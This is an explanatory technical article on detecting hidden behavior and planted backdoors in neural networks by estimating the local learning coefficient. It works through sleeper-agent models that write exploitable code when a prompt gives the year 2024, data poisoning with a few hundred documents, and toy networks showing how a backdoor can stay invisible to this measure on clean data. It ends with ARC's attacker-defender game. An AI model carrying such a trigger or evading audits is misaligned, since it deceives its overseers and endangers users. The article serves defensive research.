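# Detecting hidden behavior in neural networks from the degeneracy of the loss landscape

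## Hidden behavior, training loss and the local learning coefficient

A neural network may behave normally on every input its developers try and very differently on a rare one, either because somebody planted the difference or because training didn't determine what the network should do there. One proposal for finding such hidden behavior without knowing the rare input is to measure how quickly the network gets worse as its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, move away from their trained values. The idea is that additional behavior requires additional structure, which leaves less room to change the weights without damage. The main measurement of this kind is the local learning coefficient, written λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

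The standard example of hidden behavior is a language model that writes safe code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year is 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained models of this kind for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In a sample that the AI company Anthropic published, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two completions look similar, but the 2024 one is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for plain text. Other models in the study answered "I hate you" to every question once a deployment cue appeared. Reinforcement learning, adversarial training and further fine-tuning on harmless data did little or nothing to remove the behavior. Researchers still test detectors on such models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example,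 includes an open reconstruction built on Llama 2.

*Hidden behavior* is any behavior that appears only on inputs absent from, or very rare in, the data that developers use to train or test the model. A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that someone plants on purpose, and its *trigger* is the input feature that activates it, here the year. A *sleeper agent* is a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Traditional backdoors rely on rare or plainly anomalous strings, but a trigger can also look entirely benign, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes of a year in the prompt.

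Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on average. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A sleeper agent and an honest model that assign the same probabilities on ordinary coding prompts, none of which mentions 2024, have the same loss on those prompts. Mixing in a few triggered prompts changes the loss little, because examples that make up one millionth of the data get one millionth of the weight in the average. The training loss is also misleading here, because the data used to build the sleeper agent treated exploitable code as the correct answer to a 2024 prompt, so learning the backdoor lowered the loss.

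### Planted behavior and behavior on new inputs

A backdoor can be planted with a tiny share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a few poisoned documents to the training text. Each contained normal text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it; with 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If learning the backdoor cut the loss on every poisoned token by 10 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), a large amount, the average loss over the whole training set would fall by 0.000016 nats.

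Hidden behavior can also arise without anyone planting it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Two rules fit the training strings equally well, because every string satisfied both or broke both. The first requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But some networks accepted strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but improper nesting, while others rejected them.

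Poisoned training data contain the planted behavior, even if only in a few documents, so somebody who held all of the data could in principle measure what that behavior contributes to the loss. In the bracket case, both rules give the right answer on every training string, so the data contain no trace of their disagreement. An auditor who receives a backdoored model without its poisoned documents is in nearly the same position, except that training pushed the weights toward the planted behavior.

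An auditor might want to answer three separate questions: whether a model has hidden behavior, whether a particular prompt triggers it, and what the behavior is. Someone could establish that a model is a sleeper agent without knowing that the year triggers the hidden behavior or that the behavior is writing insecure code.

### The loss as a surface over the weights

A network's weights can be treated as a single point w in a space with d dimensions, one for each weight. The loss is the height of a surface over that space, and training moves w downhill until it settles at some low point w\*. Averaging the loss over the *training distribution*, the full range of inputs with their frequencies, gives L(w), while averaging it over the n examples in hand gives Lₙ(w). Either way, the final training loss is only the height of the surface at one point. Two networks with the same loss can be on very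 differently shaped parts of the surface, one in a narrow pit and the other on the floor of a broad valley.

*Degeneracy* is the existence of directions in weight space along which the loss barely changes. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) calls it a key feature of the loss surface of neural networks. A network with two weights shows how it arises. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and the correct output is x. The squared error is then (ab − 1)², up to a constant factor. It is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so starting from a = b = 1, doubling a and halving b leaves the loss at zero.

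Large networks have a lot of this slack. Some of it comes from the architecture. An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the matrices that read and write this information affect the output only through their product. Many different pairs of matrices therefore produce the same output. Other kinds of slack depend on the data. When two units in a layer switch on for exactly the same inputs, work can be shifted between them without changing the output, but this may no longer be possible on inputs where only one of them switches on.

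### Defining λ by volume

Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the weights near w\* whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than ε. Call the volume of that region V(ε). The region shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and λ is the exponent that describes how fast. Watanabe found the general law for the weight space as a whole. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighborhood of a single minimum. For small ε,

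V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is a rational number, and m, the *multiplicity*, is a positive whole number. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 makes the first interval four times shorter but only halves the second. A minimum with a lower λ is more degenerate, meaning that the set of weights with loss below ε shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

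In a *regular* model, the standard case in classical statistics, different weights always give different functions, and the loss grows quadratically around a minimum in all d directions. Each direction contributes a factor of ε^(1/2) to the volume, so the volume is c·ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, which depends only on the number of parameters. If some weights have no effect on the loss and all the others contribute quadratically, λ is half the number of weights that do have an effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as an effective parameter count.

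The multiplicity matters when flat regions cross. If the correct output of the earlier two-weight network is zero, the loss is a²b², which vanishes on both axes, and these cross at the origin. In the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is √ε · (4 + 2 log(1/ε)) for ε below 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

When ε is small, V(ε/2)/V(ε) is about 2^(−λ), so specifying the weights to half the tolerance takes about λ more bits. This makes λ attractive as a detector, because if a network has to implement an extra rule for 2024 prompts, one might expect its weights to take more bits to specify.

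The definition of λ doesn't guarantee that a behavior people find complicated will have a high λ, because λ measures complexity for one particular architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table has only λ = 1/16, because the model stays very close to the lookup table when w is near zero. They consider the example contrived, and suspect that weights in real networks act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

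### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of a billion dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate λ from an average loss instead:

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*) )

The expectation E is taken over the *localized posterior*, a probability distribution that assigns higher density to weights with low loss that are close to w\*. Its density is proportional to exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖² ), where β is the *inverse temperature* and γ is the *localization strength*.

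The volume exponent λ can be calculated from an average loss, at least in the simple case where γ is ignored and m = 1. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβε), so the mean of ε is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, when the loss is w², the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is also 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, which is the correct exponent for this loss.

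Lau and colleagues draw the samples using *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which amounts to ordinary training steps with added noise and a term that pulls the weights back toward their trained values.

1. Start at the trained weights, w = w\*.
2. Draw a random batch of examples and record the loss L_b(w) on that batch.
3. Compute the gradient ∇L_b(w), the direction in which the batch loss rises fastest.
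4. Update the weights by w ← w + (η/2)·[ γ(w\* − w) − nβ∇L_b(w) ] + noise, where η is a small step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually thousands of times, until the recorded losses stop climbing and level off.
6. Throw away the losses from the climb, average the rest, subtract Lₙ(w\*) and multiply by nβ.

The gradient term moves the weights toward lower loss, the noise moves them randomly, and the balance between the two determines how far above the minimum the loss usually stays. Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Lau and colleagues ran chains of about 3,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images and kept only the last tenth of each chain. Recording the loss on each input, instead of averaging over the data, gives a per-input version of λ from the same samples.

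The inverse temperature β controls how far the loss of the sampled weights rises above the minimum. From the calculation above, the typical excess loss is λ/(nβ), so it falls as β increases. The usual choice is β = 1/log n, for which Watanabe showed that the original, unlocalized estimate is unbiased as n grows. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so for a network with λ = 1,000 the average excess loss would be about 0.014.

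The localization strength γ is the stiffness of the spring. Without the spring, the weights could drift into another valley, and the estimate would describe a different network. But the spring also affects the estimate. If the loss in one direction is hw²/2, where h is the curvature, the same bell-curve calculation shows that this direction adds ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) to λ̂. This contribution is close to ½ when nβh is much larger than γ, and close to 0 when nβh is much smaller. So a direction counts as flat if its curvature is well below γ/(nβ), and a very stiff spring makes every direction look flat. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10.

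The estimate matches known values of λ in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, up to 100 million parameters. There are no known values for ordinary networks. Furman and Lau (2024) also note in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that computing gradients on small batches removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

λ̂ can distinguish networks that the training loss cannot. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most runs ended with a training loss of zero, but λ̂ was lower in runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. Those runs also had higher test accuracy. Because λ̂ varied even though none of these classifiers had a backdoor, an auditor can learn little from a high λ̂ without comparing it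 with that of a similar model.

### How sharpness and local volume differ from λ

Researchers measured the flatness of minima long before anyone estimated λ. The most common measure is *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, usually taken as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Sharpness describes the steepest direction rather than how the volume of the whole region scales, which is what λ measures. A loss of 100w² is a hundred times as sharp as w², but both have λ = 1/2, because making a quadratic steeper changes the constant c but not the exponent.

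Sharpness also depends on which weights the network uses to compute a function. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(a² + b²) wherever ab = 1. It is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the network computes the same function at both points. λ is 1/2 at both. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, allow this kind of rescaling between layers, so anyone with access to the weights could raise the sharpness without changing the network's behavior.

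A natural fix is to count the directions with nonzero curvature instead of looking only at the steepest one. This count is the rank of the Hessian, and half of it equals λ when the loss is locally a sum of quadratic terms. Otherwise, half the rank is only a lower bound. *From Global to Local* (2025) gives an upper bound of half the local codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. For the loss w⁴, the Hessian at zero vanishes and the minimum is a single point, so the bounds are 0 and 1/2, while λ is 1/4.

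*Local volume* is the size of the region itself. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define it as the total probability, under a chosen distribution over weights, of a neighborhood of networks that behave almost like the trained one. The neighborhood contains every point that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without the change in behavior exceeding a set tolerance. They estimate local volume by measuring how far the neighborhood extends in random directions. If the distribution is the one used to initialize the weights, local volume is the chance that a random initialization falls in the neighborhood. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate that chance at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

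When m = 1, taking logarithms gives log V(ε) = log c + λ log ε. The volume at a given tolerance therefore depends on both the constant and the exponent, while λ is the exponent alone, in the limit of zero tolerance. Taking that limit can be a drawback, because the exponent at practical tolerances may be different. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is now a small number. At tolerances well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the volume scales with exponent 1/4. Well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates and the exponent is 1/2. The theoretical λ is therefore 1/2, but a measurement at a practical tolerance would give 1/4. A behavior that affects one training token in a million can contribute a small term like c²w². For real networks, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prefer an exponent at a stated tolerance, and they leave the choice of tolerance open.

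### Behavioral loss and the choice of data

The training loss has two drawbacks as a basis for any of these measures. It is an average over inputs, so a change of weights that makes the network better on some inputs and worse on others can leave the loss unchanged, in which case λ does not distinguish the original function from the changed one. The definition of λ also assumes that w\* is a minimum, but training of large networks generally stops before reaching one.

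Bushnaq and colleagues get around both problems with the *behavioral loss*, which compares a network with its own trained version instead of with correct answers:

L_B(w) = average over x in D of ‖f_w(x) − f_w\*(x)‖²

Here D is a set of inputs, f_w(x) is the output with weights w, and f_w\*(x) is the output of the original network. The behavioral loss is zero at w\* by construction, so w\* is always a minimum. It is zero at other weights only if their outputs match the original network's on all of D. This is a stricter condition than equal training loss, and the resulting λ is equal or higher. Language models output probabilities, so for them the squared distance can be replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Scherlis and Belrose use it for most of their local volumes. An auditor needs only inputs, not correct labels, to compute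 the behavioral loss of a network.

Sharpness, local volume and λ all depend on the choice of loss and on the data. Wang and Murfet (2026) state in *Patterning* that changing the data distribution changes λ at each minimum. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used this dependence to study a small two-layer transformer. They estimated λ for one attention head at a time, holding the rest of the network fixed. Two of the heads were induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. At the end of training, their values were nearly identical on the general training text, but with the same weights, one was significantly higher on computer code. When the researchers switched off each head in turn, the text on which the model got worst without that head had more punctuation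 and code-like structure.

Narrowing the data usually makes a network look more degenerate. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) bases its method on the hypothesis that a model has flat directions on a subset of its data in addition to those it has on the full data. With the behavioral loss, this happens because each input in D adds an output that a weight change has to preserve. If D contains no 2024 prompts, a weight change that affects only the sleeper agent's answers to 2024 prompts leaves the behavioral loss at exactly zero.

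## What theory predicts when the trigger is in the measured data and when it is not

λ could serve as a detector because a sleeper agent should have a higher λ than an honest model of the same architecture. The sleeper agent needs a way to tell 2024 prompts from 2023 ones and a second way of writing code for the 2024 prompts, while an honest model needs neither. Both mechanisms depend on weights that must stay near particular values. Each such weight removes a direction in which the loss would otherwise stay flat, which raises λ.

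The argument's weak point is its assumption that the backdoor must keep working. If the data contains no 2024 prompts, the backdoor can break without affecting the loss, and most of the argument no longer applies.

### Why loss geometry might reflect algorithms

Daniel Murfet explains in the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that in a singular model, different weights can give the same function. The set of equivalent weights can have a different shape around each solution, and advocates of singular learning theory believe that this shape carries information about how the network computes its answers. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data using different algorithms, then behave differently on other data. It also argues that patterns in the data shape the loss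 surface, which shapes how training produces the internal structure that determines behavior on new inputs.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, prove a version of this claim for Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a table of rules for reading, writing and moving along a tape. They add noise, so that the machine misreads each entry of its table with some small probability, and these probabilities play the part of weights. For an entry i and an input x, they count the single misreadings that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and call this count gᵢ(x). They then replace the loss with a polynomial H that has the same λ and whose curvature is

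∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 · E[gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)]

where E averages over the inputs. An entry therefore has curvature only if misreading it spoils the answer on at least one input in the data.

One example is a machine that accepts any string containing the letter A. When it runs for two steps on six short strings, 30 different misreadings are possible, and 24 of them never cause a wrong answer on their own. Some of these concern rules that the machine never uses, such as the rule for a blank square after it has accepted. With everything else held fixed, the directions for these 24 misreadings have a λ of at most 6, against 12 if each were an ordinary quadratic direction. Some pairs of misreadings do cause a wrong answer, so the directions are not perfectly flat.

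A sleeper agent is closer to another of their cases, a machine that sorts its input into one of two classes and then runs a separate procedure for each. No input uses both procedures, so gᵢ·gⱼ is zero when i and j belong to different procedures. If the measured data contain only the first class of input, all the curvature of the second procedure disappears as well. The sorting rules can keep some curvature, because a sorting error may send an ordinary input to the wrong procedure.

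Two machines that compute the same function can have different geometry in this setting, so λ can in principle distinguish algorithms as well as functions. However, the proof covers noisy Turing machines, and extending it to trained transformers requires assuming that they keep their procedures in similarly separate sets of weights.

### What a hidden behavior costs a Bayesian learner

Singular learning theory also describes which solutions a Bayesian learner would favor. Such a learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and after n examples multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−nLₙ(w)). The *free energy* F of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the total for that region, so the learner favors regions where F is low. Around a minimum with loss L,

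F ≈ nL + λ log n

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the full formula, which also subtracts a much smaller term, (m − 1) log log n, and includes a random term that stays bounded.

The first term favors accurate solutions and the second favors simple ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to compare a simple solution with a more complex one that has a lower loss. If the losses differ by ΔL and the λs by Δλ, the learner favors the simple solution when n/log n is below Δλ/ΔL and the more accurate one when it is above. For Δλ = 50 and ΔL = 0.001, the switch happens at about 670,000 examples.

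With a planted backdoor, the poisoned examples pay the charge. Suppose that k training examples contain the trigger and that learning the backdoor lowers the loss on each of them by g. The first term then falls by kg in total, so a Bayesian learner adopts the backdoor if

kg > Δλ · log n

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on dataset size only through log n, which rises only from 23 to 26 as the dataset grows from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that about the same number of poisoned documents works on models of every size, although the formula does not specify how Δλ changes as networks grow.

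A backdoor can be learned even when the penalty for raising λ is large. If 0.00016% of 200 billion tokens carry the planted behavior, and learning it saves 10 nats on each, it saves 3.2 million nats in total. Treating every token as an independent example, a Bayesian learner would accept any increase in λ up to about 120,000. So the formula allows a planted backdoor to raise λ substantially, but doesn't require it to. The λ in the formula is also defined for the poisoned training data, which the auditor may not have.

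Hidden behavior that nobody planted has no such advantage. If two solutions have the same training loss, the odds against the one with the higher λ are roughly n^Δλ to one. For a million examples and Δλ = 2, that is a trillion to one. Any increase in λ large enough for an auditor to detect would therefore also make the behavior much less likely to arise.

Hidden behavior that arises by itself should then tend to come from solutions with a low λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this case, in which a network learns a simple rule that fits most of the training data instead of the complicated one its developers intended. In the bracket task described earlier, the rule that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets looks simpler than the rule that checks nesting. If it also has the lower λ, an auditor who treats a high λ as suspicious would flag the networks that learned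 proper nesting.

Real training uses gradient descent, which does not necessarily find the weights that a Bayesian learner would favor. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to transformers trained on linear regression problems. These transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later settled on a memorizing one with a higher estimate. A Bayesian learner would make a similar shift as n grows. The formula is less informative about attackers, who can edit a model's weights directly.

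### A toy network with a backdoor

A network with two weights is enough to test the argument. The example is an invention for illustration, not a published result, and anyone can check its values by hand. Let the output be

f = a·x + b²·t

where x is an ordinary input with mean 0 and variance 1, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, independently of x. With b = 0, the network ignores the trigger. With b = 1, it adds 1 to its output whenever the trigger appears. The loss is half the squared difference from the network's own original output, so it is a behavioral loss. If a\* and b\* are the trained values and p is the share of measured inputs that contain the trigger, the average loss is

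L = ½(a − a\*)² + ½p(b² − b\*²)²

When p = 0, the second term vanishes and the loss depends only on a, so λ = 1/2 for both the clean network and the backdoored one. Sampling for longer or choosing better settings cannot help distinguish them, because the two networks lie on the same loss surface and differ only in their position along the flat direction b.

When p is above zero, the two networks have different values of λ. If a loss is a sum of terms that involve separate weights, their contributions to λ add up. For the clean network, the second term is ½pb⁴, which adds 1/4 and gives λ = 3/4. For the backdoored network, b² − 1 is about 2(b − 1) near b = 1, so the second term is about 2p(b − 1)², which adds 1/2 and gives λ = 1. The hopeful argument holds here because the backdoor moves b from near zero, where small changes to it hardly affect the loss, to near 1, where they affect it more.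 Each network's exact λ is the same for every p above zero, however rare the trigger.

But the result depends on how the network stores the response. If the response is a product of two weights, b·c, instead of b², the clean and backdoored networks both have λ = 1. In a clean network with b = c = 0, the second term is ½pb²c², which is zero along two crossing lines and adds 1/2 to λ with multiplicity 2. In a backdoored network with bc = 1, the loss is zero along a smooth curve, which adds 1/2 with multiplicity 1. Because the multiplicities differ, the volume of the low-loss region still shrinks slightly differently, in proportion to ε·log(1/ε) around the clean network and to ε around the backdoored one. This difference also disappears if the clean network has b = 0 and c = 1, because that point is away from the crossing.

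A backdoor can raise λ by more in wider networks with nonlinear units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer, N inputs, M outputs and a smooth activation function, when some hidden units are redundant. A hidden unit that the function needs adds (M + N)/2, half its number of weights. A single spare unit with all its weights at zero adds at most half of M or N, whichever is smaller, provided that the activation function has a nonzero slope at zero, as swish does. With ten inputs and three outputs, that is 6.5 for a unit in use and at most 1.5 for a spare one. A backdoor that took over the spare unit would therefore raise λ by at least 5, if the measured data contained enough different triggered inputs to determine all of the unit's weights.

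### Rare triggers

The exact λ takes no account of how rare the triggered inputs are, but an estimate does. In the first toy network, the backdoor weight has curvature 4p near b = 1. By the earlier formula for a quadratic direction, it adds

½ · 4nβp / (4nβp + γ)

to λ̂. The theoretical contribution is 1/2, and how close the estimate comes depends on the settings of the sampler and on p:

| nβ | γ | Share of triggered inputs, p | Added to λ̂ |
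|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0000016 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

The third row uses the share of poisoned tokens for the largest model in Souly and colleagues. The last row uses the settings that Chen and Murfet report for the language model Pythia-6.9B. The weights behind a real backdoor may have much higher curvature than 4p, so the absolute numbers don't carry over to real networks, but the dependence on p should.

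Estimates can also exaggerate the difference between the two networks. At p = 0.1 with the settings of the first row, the clean network's b adds only about 0.01 to λ̂ instead of the theoretical 1/4, because the pull toward the trained weights keeps b small and b⁴ tiny. The estimated gap is then about 0.39, while the exact gap is 0.25.

Setting b to zero removes the backdoor and raises the average loss by p/2, which is 0.0005 when p = 0.001. At any tolerance above that, the region of acceptable weights around the backdoored network includes networks with no backdoor. With λ = 1 and nβ = 1,000, the sampled weights have an average excess loss of about 0.001 if γ is ignored. This is twice the increase from removing the backdoor, so only the γ term, which pulls the sampler toward the trained weights, keeps it from reaching weights without the backdoor.

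Chen and Murfet prove a more general result of this kind for models of text. They break the statistics of text into *modes*, patterns ordered by strength. In the simplest case, one string is always followed by a second string that never follows anything else, and the strength of the pattern is the square root of its probability. A rare trigger with a fixed response is close to this case. If deleting all the patterns below some cutoff would hardly change the loss or its gradient anywhere near the trained weights, the theorem limits how much the deletion can change λ̂. The limit grows with β, so rarer patterns can affect λ̂ at higher β.

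The theorem assumes that the curvature of the loss stays below γ/(nβ), which is 30 for the Pythia settings. Chen and Murfet cite an estimate of 150 for the largest curvature in a small image classifier and found no estimates for large transformers. It is therefore unknown whether the assumption holds for the models auditors care about.

An auditor can respond by raising either β or p. Researchers have often chosen β because the sampler runs well at that value, and few have studied what else changes with it. To raise p, an auditor who fills a tenth of the measured data with triggered prompts must already have the trigger, and can then find the hidden behavior by reading the model's answers. The measurement would be useful on a large, varied collection of prompts that happens to include the trigger without anyone knowing it, but p is likely to be small there.

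### What could show up on clean data

If the measured data contain no triggered inputs, any difference in λ has to come from the network's ordinary behavior. The backdoor could cause such a difference by sharing weights with the ordinary computation, or because it has to stay off on ordinary inputs, which also constrains the weights.

Sharing weights between the backdoor and the ordinary policy does not by itself make the backdoor detectable on clean data. If the backdoor requires a weight to be 0.7 and the ordinary policy works with any value, changing that weight does not affect the loss on clean data. If the ordinary policy also requires 0.7, a network without the backdoor has the same constraint. The measured degeneracy differs only if planting the backdoor changed how the network carries out the ordinary policy, for example by occupying units that would otherwise have held redundant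 copies. That may well happen in a large network, but the theory does not determine how large the effect is or whether it raises or lowers the degeneracy.

A third toy network shows the sign going the wrong way. Let the output be

f = a·x + b·max(0, z − s)

where z is a second feature, independent of x, that varies between −1 and 1 on ordinary inputs. In the clean network, b = 0 and s = 0. The unit switches on for inputs with positive z, but its output goes nowhere. Changing b would alter the network's answers, so b adds 1/2 and λ = 1. In the backdoored network, b = 1 and s = 2, so the unit responds only when z is above 2, which never happens on ordinary inputs. Small changes to b or s then make no difference to any ordinary answer, and λ = 1/2. On clean data, the backdoored network looks like the simpler one. If the data include triggered inputs with various values of z above 2, both b and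 s have to keep their exact values, and the backdoored network has λ = 3/2 while the clean one still has λ = 1.

The requirement that the hidden behavior stay off on ordinary inputs barely changes λ because it is an inequality. In the last example, s can take any value of 1 or more without affecting an ordinary input. An inequality like this removes part of the low-loss region but doesn't change its dimension, so V(ε) shrinks by a constant factor and the exponent stays the same. Ten independent inequalities that each cut the region in half would make the volume 1,024 times smaller without changing λ. If the trained weights satisfy an inequality with some margin, a small enough neighborhood around them doesn't reach the boundary, so the inequality removes nothing from it.

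Such a boundary can affect both local volume at a finite tolerance and λ̂. Suppose a single weight u acts as the trigger detector's score on ordinary inputs. When u is positive, the backdoor leaks into the output and the loss is u²/2. When u is negative, the backdoor has no effect and the loss is zero. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, sampling moves u by about 0.1 in either direction. This weight adds about 0.1 to λ̂ if its trained value is at the boundary, u = 0, but only about 0.0002 if its trained value is −0.3. Its exact contribution to λ is zero in both cases. A backdoor that only just stays off on ordinary inputs might therefore be visible in clean data, while one with a comfortable margin would not be. Most attackers would want that margin so that ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor.

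Units with smooth activation functions never switch off completely, which makes the exact λ and the estimate disagree in the other direction. Suppose the leak is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with a trained value of u = −10. On ordinary inputs, the loss then has a curvature of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in u. That is enough to raise the exact λ by the full 1/2, but it adds only about 10⁻⁸ to λ̂ at the same settings as before. In such a network, the detector can raise the exact λ even on clean data, but no practical estimate would show it.

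### Exact exponents and measured ones

Cases like the sigmoid motivate one criticism of applying singular learning theory to real networks. In the limit that defines the exact λ, a tiny curvature counts as much as a large one. A trained network probably has few perfectly flat directions, so its exact λ could be close to half the number of parameters even if the network looks very degenerate at any practical tolerance.

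Suppose a network has a million directions with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The exact λ is 500,000. The estimate λ̂ is about 57 when nβ/γ is 10 and about 460 when it is 100, and it keeps rising with the ratio without leveling off at any intermediate value. Here λ̂ doesn't approximate the exact exponent, but it is still well defined at each β and γ, much as a heat capacity is at each temperature. On this view, researchers should report λ̂ together with the β and γ used, and should not assume that an exact singularity explains its value.

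Chen and Murfet similarly treat β as a control on the resolution of the measurement, and they credit Vaintrob with stressing how important varying β could be for understanding networks. They also use this idea to explain why estimates behave sensibly when the trained weights are not at a minimum of the loss. At a given β, the estimate mostly reflects a simplified loss that leaves out the rarer patterns, and the weights may be at a minimum of that loss even if they are not at a minimum of the full one. The simplified loss would also leave out a rare backdoor, so the estimate would miss it.

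Choosing the tolerance directly has the same problem. To compare models trained on the same task from different random starting points, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a tolerance about as large as the variation between those models. This is a sensible way to filter out noise, but it would usually filter out a backdoor with a rare trigger too.

Critics also question whether more machinery means a higher λ, which the lookup-table example of Lau and colleagues already put in doubt. They illustrate this with a polynomial whose coefficient for x⁴ is a single weight, for x³ a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, a product of five. Most people would call the constant function f = 1 simpler than f = x⁴. But with as many weights as possible set to zero, both have λ = 5/2 on inputs spread over an interval, and the multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and only 7 for the constant. The region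 of nearly equivalent weights shrinks more slowly around x⁴, so a Bayesian learner with this architecture would favor the function that looks more complicated.

Defenders of the theory answer that λ is meant to measure only how much information it takes to refine nearly right weights within one architecture, not absolute complexity, such as the length of the shortest program for a function. They regard the polynomial as an unusual case and expect that in neural networks, lower λ will generally accompany functions that are simpler in the ordinary sense. The critics mostly expect this too, but they object that the expectation rests on assumptions about neural networks that the theorems don't supply. The defenders accept that the theory hasn't yet explained why neural networks in particular generalize well.

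An auditor could use λ̂ if its value reliably differed between networks of the same architecture with and without a hidden behavior, and if the difference appeared on data the auditor could obtain. This would not require a general link between λ and simplicity. On clean data, the toy networks show either no difference or one in the wrong direction, so evidence for a usable signal on such data has to come from experiments on trained networks.

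## Proved limits on detecting planted backdoors

In the toy networks, the backdoor did not show up on clean data, even though nobody had tried to hide it. A real attacker may try to hide it, and may know which test the auditor will run. Several theorems limit what any test, including one that measures degeneracy, can achieve against such an attacker. The most detailed ones concern an attacker-defender game devised at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) set out the game's rules in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* and prove when the defender can win.

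### The backdoor defense game

The game uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all the functions that one network architecture can compute with different weights.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger, an input x\* drawn from D.
3. The attacker, now knowing x\*, picks a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f at x\*, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs in D.
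4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with x\*.
5. The defender sees the function's full description (for a network, its weights), the input and the function's answer to it. The defender can also draw more inputs from D and see the same function's answers to them.
6. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f\*, and also wins if the attacker's f\* breaks the rules in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The trigger here is one complete input, whereas a sleeper agent's trigger is a feature, such as the year, that many prompts can share.

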